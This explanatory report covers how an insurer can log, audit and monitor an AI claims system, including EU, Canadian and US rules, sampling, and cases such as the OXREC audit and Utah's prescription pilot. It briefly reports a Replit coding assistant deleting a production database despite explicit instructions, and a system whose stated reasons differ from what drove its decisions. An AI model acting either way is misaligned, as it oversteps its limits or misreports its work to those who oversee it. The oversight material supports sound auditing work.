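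Rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. A computer that keeps only three digits would add 0.4 to 100, round the result to 100, add another 0.4, and get 100 again. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but a model adds a huge number of values, and if two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide between them. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the text may diverge.

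The order changes from one run to the next because a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a different batch size can lead the software to add the numbers in a different order. By contrast, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a graphics chip gives exactly the same result every time it repeats one multiplication on the same data. The insurer's result may therefore depend on how busy the supplier's server was at 09:14, which the insurer cannot record or recreate.

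Software can remove this effect by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. A forum summary of the lab's work, also called *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different texts with standard software and only one with the modified version, which ran more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a program for running models. An insurer that runs an open model on its own machines can turn this option on. One that rents a commercial model depends on its supplier for this, and should measure agreement over many runs instead of expecting an exact match.

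Even a perfect replay does not reveal the reasons for a decision. System D referred claims because of the regional office's header, but its memos cited medical letters. Each replay would produce the same referrals and the same citations. *DNative-Twin* (2026), which proposes recording agents' decisions as graphs, similarly points out that outputs can agree when the mechanisms behind them differ. To learn what affected the decision, the evaluator has to change something and run the case again. A good record makes this possible months later. For example, the evaluator can add the radiologist's letter to the evidence the model received in March and see whether the claim goes to a specialist.

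### How much evidence different systems leave

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, April 2026) compares how much of this evidence four kinds of decision system produce. It rates each kind on six properties: the context of the decision, its logic, the boundary between one outcome and another, signs of its quality, any override or escalation, and its timing. A property is "fillable" if the system's design supplies the evidence without extra logging, and "partially fillable" if extra logging or tools could recover it.

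| Kind of system | Fillable | Partially fillable | Out of reach | Fillable ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule engine | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Machine learning combined with rules | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Machine learning with human oversight | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Several AI agents that delegate to each other | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.00 |

Anyone who has a rule engine's inputs and rules can reconstruct its decision. Decisions made by the hybrid systems are easier to reconstruct than those made by machine learning with human oversight, even though the hybrid systems are more automated, because their rules give an exact threshold and a stated trigger for each escalation. Decisions made by agents are hard to reconstruct because they result from a chain of delegated steps, the model's reasoning is inaccessible, and each agent keeps only a partial log.

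Solozobov based these ratings on the design of each kind of system, without examining any logs, and leaves empirical validation to future work. The ranking stays the same under a different scoring rule that gives half credit for partially fillable properties, with ratios of 0.92, 0.75, 0.58 and 0.17. The zero for agents is less secure, because Solozobov defines some evidence as unrecoverable whatever logging is added, then proposes extra logging that would make two of the four out-of-reach properties partially fillable. The zero also applies only to systems in which several agents delegate work among themselves, which excludes a single model with a search tool.

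The insurer's system is closer to the hybrid kind if ordinary software compares the stated probability with the threshold, because the record then contains the exact rule that closed the claim.

Solozobov also describes how even a complete record cannot reveal evidence that the system should have received but didn't. Suppose an intake error drops the radiologist's letter from claim 4471 before the file reaches the system. The record would still be complete and accurate, but the claim would look like any other minor strain.

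Few measurements of real agent logs exist. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) applied a reconstruction program to sample logs in six common formats, including those of Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. The program fully recovered two to six of seven properties, depending on the format. With half credit for partial recovery, the formats scored from 42.9% to 85.7%. The program recovered the agent's action in all six formats and the model's reasoning in none. In three formats, it found no evidence of the policy the agent was supposed to follow.

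That study used one hand-made example per format and no logs from systems in use, and its author also wrote the program and the list of properties. The scores are not enough evidence to rank the companies' products, and what an organisation can recover also depends on its own settings. The general pattern is still plausible. The study also examines a real case from July 2025, when a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions against such changes. Solozobov could establish from public reports that the deletion happened, but not which policy was in force or under what authority the assistant acted.

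*Auditable Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that the public default settings of agent software are not ready for an audit. It also tested whether anyone can repair a poor log afterwards. With all identity labels removed, its method identified the right agent in 22% to 24% of cases, which is too few for an insurer to rely on when answering a complaint. Other methods did so in at most 4% of cases.

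### Protecting the record and deleting it

An investigator needs to know that nobody has changed the record since it was made. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes how an inquiry fails when logs are scattered across several systems with no guarantee that they are unaltered, and proposes binding the entries cryptographically.

A hash chain is a common way to make changes to a log detectable. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes the stated probability of claim 4471 from 6% to 12%, that entry's hash changes and no longer matches the copy in the next entry. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash, so the insurer should send the latest hash to an outsider each day, perhaps its auditor. If someone then changes an earlier entry and recomputes the chain, it will no longer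 match the hash the auditor holds.

Chaining the log entries makes storage tamper-evident, which means that people can't alter the record without leaving signs. It doesn't show that the entries were true when the system wrote them, and it can't reveal a decision that was never logged, because an entry that was never written leaves no gap in the chain. The architecture's designers describe its records as complete by construction, but that can hold only for decisions that pass through the component that writes the records.

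A permanent record conflicts with privacy. The record of claim 4471 contains a person's medical details, and European data protection law limits how long an organisation may keep such data and lets people have it erased in some circumstances. Deleting an entry from the middle of a hash chain breaks the chain, so an insurer that writes medical reports directly into it has to choose between keeping the chain intact and deleting the data when the law requires it.

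The insurer can avoid that choice by keeping the documents in ordinary storage and putting only their hashes in the chain. It can then delete the documents without breaking the chain. Anyone can recover a date of birth from a plain hash by trying every date, so the insurer should mix a secret random value into each hash and delete that value along with the document. *Soei* filters out sensitive fields before they enter storage.

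Both approaches limit what an investigator can later check. After deletion, the chain still proves that a decision existed, but nobody can reconstruct it. A field that the filter removes is missing from the start, so if the filter strips out medical details, nobody can check whether the system read the medical report correctly. The insurer should therefore decide which fields an investigation would need, restrict who can read them, and keep them for as long as a claimant can still complain or sue.

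### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes its logging duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI for certain listed uses, such as hiring and credit checks, and AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed several of these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A provider is the organisation that develops a system, and a deployer is one that uses it.

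| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime | 2 December 2027 (listed uses) or 2 August 2028 (regulated products) |
| 19 | Providers keep the logs for at least six months | Same dates |
| 26 | Deployers keep the logs they control for at least six months | Same dates |
| 86 | Deployers explain certain decisions to the people they affect | 2 August 2026 |

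The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose. It lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, so providers of other systems have to decide for themselves what to log. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) places this duty and the AI Act's technical documentation at the lowest of four levels. At that level, authorities can monitor the system as a whole, but the logs need not be detailed enough to recover the steps behind a single decision. Rerunning one step with a change requires a higher level still.

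The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19, which DATUREX, a German data protection firm, reproduces in full, sets the same minimum for providers. An insurer that kept its logs for exactly six months would have deleted the March record by September, three months before the complaint. Under both articles, financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign competent people to oversee the system, but it does not specify how to record what they did.

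Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation when a deployer uses a high-risk system for one of the listed purposes and the decision seriously affects them. The deployer has to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, notes that this right covers decisions in which a human took part. To give the explanation, a deployer would need the system's output, the handler's part in the decision and the grounds for the result, but the article does not prescribe a form for any of them.

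The 2026 amendment did not postpone Article 86, but the article's effect for now is doubtful. Under the amended Article 111, the Act binds operators of high-risk systems that are on the market before the new dates only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. Read literally, this rule exempts private deployers from Article 86 until December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

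The list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but does not name claims handling, so the insurer in the example may have no duties under these four articles. A hospital that uses AI for emergency triage or a bank that uses it for credit checks probably will have such duties.

### Data protection law and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies to claims handling, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the leading case, in which an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically rated the customer's credit as insufficient. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according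 to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*.

The Court ruled that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. It must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", according to the judgment as quoted by datenschutz notizen, a German data protection site. IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, adds that the person must be able to tell which of their personal data the company used. The company does not have to hand over its algorithm. If it claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

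The words "actually applied" make the ruling demanding for record-keepers. A claimant cannot learn what happened in March from a general description of the model, so the insurer needs the inputs, model version and threshold from that day. A memo that the model wrote to justify its decision may not describe what was actually applied either. The Court suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. An insurer can find this out by rerunning the case with altered data, if it kept enough records to do so.

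The ruling does not list the fields a record should contain or set a retention period. It also leaves open how to state the "principles" of a language model whose reasoning nobody can read directly. These rights concern decisions that a machine makes alone, so an organisation may argue that they don't apply when a handler approves every closure. The record of a 14-second approval would then be important evidence about whether the handler actually made the decision.

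### Canada and the United States

*Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), applies directly to insurers and takes effect on 1 May 2027. Under the guideline, an institution should record for every model at least an identifier, a description, a risk rating, the owner, the developer and the origin. If a model's risk is more than negligible, the institution should also record details such as the version, the deployment date, the approver, the data sources, the approved uses and the known limitations.

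All of these fields describe the model rather than individual decisions. An insurer could fill in every one and still be unable to tell which documents the system retrieved for a particular claim. The version and deployment date would at least help an investigator identify which model was running on a given date. Under the guideline, institutions should also keep a retired model and its documentation for a set period, which could make it possible to replay a decision later.

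During consultation, some institutions asked what to do about suppliers that refuse to share documentation. OSFI replied in its letter on *Guideline E-23* that it had made no exception for such suppliers, and that each institution has to make sure its suppliers provide enough documentation. An insurer that rents a language model should therefore require dated versions and notice of changes in its contract.

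In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, give applicants a right to reasons when a lender refuses them credit. The lender must state the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. For consumer credit, the lender must keep the application, the information it used and the notice of refusal for 25 months.

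These duties cover lending, not insurance claims, and they do not require a lender to keep the model version, the instructions or the threshold. Without these records, a lender would struggle to show that its stated reasons were accurate. If a language model refuses an applicant for one reason but its letter instead cites low income and short employment, the letter may breach the rule even if both are true of the applicant.

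## Measuring the system in use and deciding whether to keep it

A test set includes the right answers, but once a system handles real claims, those answers come late or not at all. Specialists check the claims that the insurer's system refers to them, but usually no one examines a closed claim unless the claimant complains, perhaps months later.

### Outcomes that only some cases reveal

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to explain the selective labels problem. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have turned up in court. Evaluators can therefore test a tool that predicts missed court dates only on people judges released, who may differ from those they detained.

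Suppose the insurer runs System B on 10,000 claims a month. It refers 1,600, of which 800 turn out to need review, and closes the other 8,400. These figures don't show how many of the closed claims also needed review, so the system could be catching anywhere from 9% of the claims that need review (if all the closed ones did) to 100% (if none did).

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges of this kind and gives two assumptions that allow a single estimate. The first is that, among cases that look alike on record, whether the outcome was observed is unrelated to what it was. A judge who notices something in court that isn't in the file breaks this assumption. The second is that every kind of case has some chance of having its outcome observed. Software that closes every claim below 9% breaks it, because a claim at 5% is never reviewed.

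If the insurer picks closed claims at random and has specialists review them, both assumptions hold by design. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone* (2026) similarly recommends that companies using offline tests to decide which AI product changes to release send a random fraction of the approved changes to a live experiment. Otherwise, a company stops measuring the real effect of the changes it approves, and can't notice if the tests stop predicting that effect.

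In medicine, the missing outcome can't always be recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies forecasts of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' outcomes can be observed. For the uncertain cases, it compares the model's forecasts with experts' guesses about what would have happened. An insurer is better placed because a specialist can still open a closed file, though the claimant may have repaired the damaged car by then.

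About 2.4% of the claims that System B closes need review, so at the insurer's own costs, a random review costs more than it saves on average. If an unnecessary review costs 1 unit, each random review wastes an average of 0.98 units and saves 0.24 by catching misses. The insurer accepts the net cost of 0.74 units in exchange for the information the review provides.

### How many closed claims to review

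Suppose specialists review 300 random closed claims and find no misses. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean sample would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

A rate above 1% would make this result even less likely, so the insurer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. After n clean reviews, the upper limit is approximately 3/n, so the insurer would need 3,000 clean reviews to lower it to 0.1%.

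A rate of 1% may still be too high. Among 8,400 closed claims, it means 84 misses a month, with a cost of 840.

A random sample also says little about rare, expensive cases, such as spinal injuries that look minor. If these make up one closed claim in 200, 22% of samples of 300 will include none, so the insurer should sample them separately. A month's plan might look like this:

| Closed claims | Number | Reviewed | Misses found | Estimated misses |
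|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible spinal injury | 40 | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Others with a stated probability of 5% to 9% | 1,160 | 290 | 25 | 100 |
| All the rest | 7,200 | 300 | 4 | 96 |
| Total | 8,400 | 630 | 33 | 200 |

In the third row, specialists review one claim in 24, so each miss they find counts as 24 in the estimate. The estimated miss rate is 200/8,400, or 2.4%. Dividing 33 by 630 would give 5.2%, which is too high because the plan picks risky claims for review more often.

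The estimate is rough because four misses in 300 claims are compatible with anything from about 25 to 245 misses among the 7,200. The insurer should therefore pool several months of data before drawing conclusions about that group. If the reviews happen before the claimants get their letters, 597 are needless and 33 prevent a miss, for a net cost of 267 a month, compared with 2,800 for the system's errors.

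*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) adds two rules for such plans. Managers should record the probability with which they selected each case, which they need to weight the results correctly. They should also keep a minimum review rate in every segment, such as each language or type of task, because an adequate average rate can leave some segments with no reviews.

An evaluator who doesn't know where the weak segments are can use early results to guide later sampling. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tried this on a system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as their housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The adaptive method soon concentrated on the weak categories, even though they weren't identified in advance.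 An insurer could use this method to look for faults while keeping a separate random sample to estimate the overall fault rate.

"Anytime-valid" in the title describes methods that keep the overall chance of a false alarm below a fixed limit, however often someone checks the results. A common mistake is to repeat an ordinary test without allowing for the number of repeats. If the insurer tests a fresh sample every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even if nothing has changed.

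### Using a model to label more cases

A language model can review far more closed claims than specialists can, but it also makes errors. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a live system in which models label content that may break a platform's rules. Before using a measure, the team compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three people, and goes ahead only if the differences are within set limits. People then check a random sample of each day's items.

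The insurer can use the human checks to correct the model's estimate. Suppose a model reviews all 8,400 closed claims and marks 3% as having needed a specialist. In a random sample of 300 of them, the model marks nine claims and the specialists mark seven. The model's rate in the sample is too high by 2/300, or about 0.7 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for all the claims is 2.3%.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) similarly combined a few human labels with many model labels to monitor question-answering models. This raised alarms sooner after the questions changed, and more accurate labelling models gave tighter estimates. The human labels remain essential because the labelling model may make the same errors as the model being monitored. Tang and Zheng (2026) note in *Typed Decision Models*, a review of models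 that return probabilities for fixed options, that a stronger model used as a backup may repeat the first model's confident errors.

### Signals that need no outcomes

Some measurements are available the same day, without any specialist. They can show that something has changed, but seldom whether the change is harmful.

| Signal | What a change may mean | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | New kinds of claims, or a changed model | Claims that look the same but have become riskier |
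| Share of claims handed over | More incomplete files, or a less certain model | Errors made with high confidence |
| Share of recommendations overruled | Worse recommendations, or new handlers | Errors that the handlers approve |
| Cited sources | A search tool that returns an old policy | A document that the tool has never returned |

The evaluator has to know how much each signal varies when nothing is wrong. If the system usually refers 16% of 1,000 weekly claims, chance alone will move the count between about 137 and 183. A hailstorm that brings in hundreds of simple car claims will lower the referred share even if the system is working properly.

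Stable signals are only weak evidence that the system is still working well. If fraudsters learn which injuries the system treats as minor, their claims will get the same low probabilities as honest ones, and the signals in the table may not change.

### A fault present from the first day

All of these signals come from comparing the system with its own past, so they can't reveal a fault that was there from the start. OXREC, an algorithm that estimates the risk that a suspect or offender will commit another crime within two years, had several such faults. Dutch probation services use its estimates when advising prosecutors and judges, and according to Security Management they ran it about 44,000 times a year.

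The country's justice inspectorate, Inspectie JenV, examined the algorithm between January and October 2025. Its audit, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, found that the software had swapped two formulas since its introduction in 2018, using the formula for prisoners on people who were not in prison, and the other way round. It also had the wrong number for drug problems, 0.512 instead of 0.571.

For every combination of inputs, the inspectors compared the risk category that the services' version produced with the correct one. For reoffending in general, the category was too low in 14.4% of combinations and too high in 6.7%. For violent reoffending, it was wrong in about 6%. These cases were simulated, so the error rates among real people may have been different.

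Even with correct software, the formula itself would have had problems. It came from data on Swedish prisoners between 2001 and 2009, and the Dutch services defined 11 of its 13 variables differently. Its AUROC fell from 0.75 in Sweden to 0.68 in the Netherlands. A validation in 2018 found that the predicted risks were too high, and the developer lowered everyone's score in the same way, which could not improve the ranking of people by risk. The services never used the data they collected from 2018 onwards to retrain the formula.

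Simple checks would probably have exposed the swap years earlier. Someone could have calculated a dozen cases by hand from the published formula. By 2020 the services could also have compared predictions with reoffending, separately for prisoners and others. Supervision may have prevented some crimes, which complicates that comparison, but the services should still have questioned errors that went in opposite directions for the two groups.

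The inspectors warned the services' directors in July 2025. The services corrected the swap that autumn and stopped using OXREC on 12 February 2026. According to the government's response, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), staff would themselves continue to assess the risk of reoffending during the pause, and colleagues would check their assessments. The services planned to verify all of the software before using OXREC again. Nobody can establish whether the errors changed any advice or sentence, because nobody can reconstruct the human judgement in each case.

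The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that an earlier pause had not seemed possible. At 44,000 uses a year, staff would have run the algorithm about 25,000 times between the warning and the pause, though for part of that time it ran without the swap. An insurer should therefore decide in advance who will handle claims if it has to switch its system off, and practise switching it off.

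### Which tests to repeat after a change

A full evaluation after every small change would cost too much, so the insurer needs to know which tests each change could affect.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model or reasoning setting | All of them |
| Instructions | Calibration, use of the costs, requests and handovers, stated reasons |
| Policies or other documents | Search for decisive evidence, support for citations, effect of changed clauses |
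| Threshold or other software rule | Cases calculated by hand, including some just above and below the threshold |
| Handlers' screen or workload | Planted errors |

After any of these changes, the evaluator should also run a fixed set of about 1,000 recent claims through the old and new versions. Some decisions will differ by chance. In the studies that Tang and Zheng reviewed, Jev, a commercial decision model, changed 4 of 510 labels in one identical repeat and at most 1.33% of decisions in another. All the studies tested essentially one version within days of its release, so they could not show how many decisions an update would change.

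Suppose ten of the insurer's decisions change when the old version runs twice on the same 1,000 claims, and 60 change when the new version replaces it. Specialists need to review only those 60, because both versions decide the other 940 the same way. If the new version is right in 35 and the old one in 25, accuracy has risen slightly, though a lead at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eight. But if the 35 are needless reviews avoided and the 25 are new misses, the update adds 215 to the cost of every 1,000 claims.

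This comparison can't detect errors that both versions share. The insurer also has to replace some of the claims regularly, or the set will stop resembling current work.

### Combining the measures

Suppose a system scores 0.95 for traceability, 0.90 for reasoning, 0.90 for uncertainty handling and 0.30 for evidence use. Its average of 0.76 sounds acceptable, even though the system mostly ignores the evidence it should use. The supplier could raise the average by improving the records without fixing this problem. The insurer should therefore set a minimum score for each property.

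A weighted average doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to choose the weights. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) scored seven models on 975 questions for correctness, consistency, robustness to rewording, logical coherence, efficiency, and stability of the reasoning text. It then combined the six scores using seven sets of weights, each meant for a different use.

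In the first version of the paper, the ranking depended heavily on the weights. DeepSeek-V3 came second when accuracy had priority and fifth with weights for legal work, while GPT-4o-mini rose from fourth to second. The researchers later corrected how they extracted and compared answers, and most of this effect disappeared. Six of the seven sets of weights now give the same ranking. Only the weights for small devices, which give half the total to efficiency, change it. With these weights, Gemini 2.5 Flash leads DeepSeek-V3 by 0.662 to 0.657, and Phi-2 leads Qwen2.5-1.5B by 0.460 to 0.459. The paper has no significance tests for these gaps.

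The correction changed the models' rankings more than most changes to the weights did. With equal weights, it moved GPT-4o-mini from second place to fifth. An insurer should therefore check by hand that its scoring works before debating the weights.

The revised results also show how an average can count one quality several times. A model that does well on correctness, consistency, robustness or efficiency now tends to do well on all four (the correlation between correctness and consistency went from 0.16 to 0.93). Coherence had no clear relation to correctness. On one set of yes-or-no questions, Phi-2 scored 0.97 for coherence but got 52% of the answers right. Şenol and colleagues measured coherence only as the absence of contradictions between neighbouring steps, so a wrong argument can easily score well.

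Setting a minimum for each test can also lead the insurer to reject a good system by chance. If a good system has a 5% chance of failing each of seven tests, it has a 30% chance of failing at least one. When the plausible range for a result includes the minimum, the insurer should collect more cases before deciding. Among systems that clearly pass every test, it can choose the one with the lowest total cost.

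### A scorecard with four possible results

The insurer fixes the limits before it sees the results. After three months, its scorecard might look like this:

| Property | Measure | Limit | Car claims | Medical claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results | Closed claims that needed review | At most 3% | 0.8% | **8%** |
| Evidence use | Decisive documents found | At least 95% | 97% | **81%** |
| Calibration | Claims needing review among those rated about 5% | 3% to 7% | 4% | **14%** |
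| Action | Decisions that contradict the stated probability | At most 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Handing over | Incomplete files noticed | At least 90% | 94% | 92% |
| Stated reasons | Misleading explanations after a planted note, as a share of all claims | At most 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Traceability | Decisions that someone can trace from end to end | At least 99% | 99.6% | 99.5% |

The scorecard ends in one of four decisions:

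- **Keep** the system if it meets every limit.
- **Restrict** it if the failures affect only a kind of claim that ordinary software can recognise in advance.
- **Repair** it if the failures affect claims in general and somebody has found the cause. People decide the claims until the repaired system passes the tests again.
- **Withdraw** it if nobody can find the cause, if a repair has failed, or if the system costs more than the best alternative.

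Here the insurer should restrict the system. All three failures concern medical claims and probably happened because the model never receives the radiologist's letter and so underestimates the risk. The system can go on deciding car claims. It can also keep referring medical claims to specialists, but a handler should look at each medical claim it would otherwise close.

Without the restriction, the system closes about 1,800 medical claims a month and misses 8% of them, or 144, which costs 1,440. If handlers cost 0.3 per claim in staff time and 0.4 in mistakes, as in the earlier example, they cost 1,260 for the same claims. The restriction therefore saves the insurer only 180 a month, and nothing if the handlers are overworked. This gives the insurer good reason to repair the search tool quickly and then repeat the tests on medical claims.

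The Dutch probation services in effect chose repair, because the swapped formulas affected nearly everyone.

### Who should do the measuring

The head of claims knows the work best, but may have chosen the system and promised savings from it. Diakopoulos (2026) argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that conflicts of interest can compromise an audit, and that "evaluation" or "assurance" may be a better name for a product team's check of its own work. An internal audit can still be valuable if the unit doing it has enough power and independence. Outsiders are usually more independent, but they need the organisation to give them access. At a minimum, they need to run cases through the system, and some faults show up only in the code or the data. The inspectors found OXREC's swapped formulas by examining the code, its version history and its design documents.

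A pilot in Utah shows why independence matters. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state allows Doctronic's AI agent to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to Healthesystems, physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals before the prescriptions reach a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. Fortune (2026) instead describes a first stage of 250 renewals per medication category, followed by checks on 10% of cases.

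Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. But the physicians worked for Doctronic, and the state has since begun its own review. The state's medical licensing board had asked for the pilot to be suspended. Utah's AI office replied that physicians still check every recommendation in this phase, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*.

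The 9% of disagreements could be matters of taste or dangerous errors, so an independent reviewer should classify them by severity. Even with no dangerous errors in 250 patients, the true rate could still be about 1.2%.

The insurer's internal audit department could draw the samples and report to the board, while specialists from outside the claims team review the files. An outside auditor could repeat part of the work each year and after any serious failure. If a review takes 20 minutes, the 630 monthly reviews take 210 hours, slightly more than one full-time specialist works in a month. A small insurer with 500 claims a month can't afford this plan. It could pool a year's results, but a fault might then go unnoticed for most of that year. It may do better to have a person check every closure.

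### When people optimise the measures

A measure becomes less useful once somebody's bonus or contract depends on it. If the insurer rewards a low miss rate among closed claims, managers may send every slightly difficult claim to the handlers, and the rate will fall while the handlers' backlog grows. If the insurer treats overruled recommendations as a sign of trouble, handlers may stop overruling them. A supplier who knows which 1,000 claims are used for retesting can adjust the system's instructions until it gets those claims right, without improving its performance on others.

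Even an honest specialist may hesitate to call a closure a mistake if they know that the system closed the claim and a colleague approved it. The insurer can mix closed and referred claims and remove the system's decision, so that the specialist judges each claim only on its file.

The insurer can also make other distortions harder. It can report the miss rate next to coverage and the handlers' workload, so that a manager can't improve one figure by quietly worsening another. The audit department can withhold the retest claims from the supplier and replace a third of them every quarter. If the system does much better on the old claims than on equally difficult new ones, somebody has probably tuned it to the old ones.
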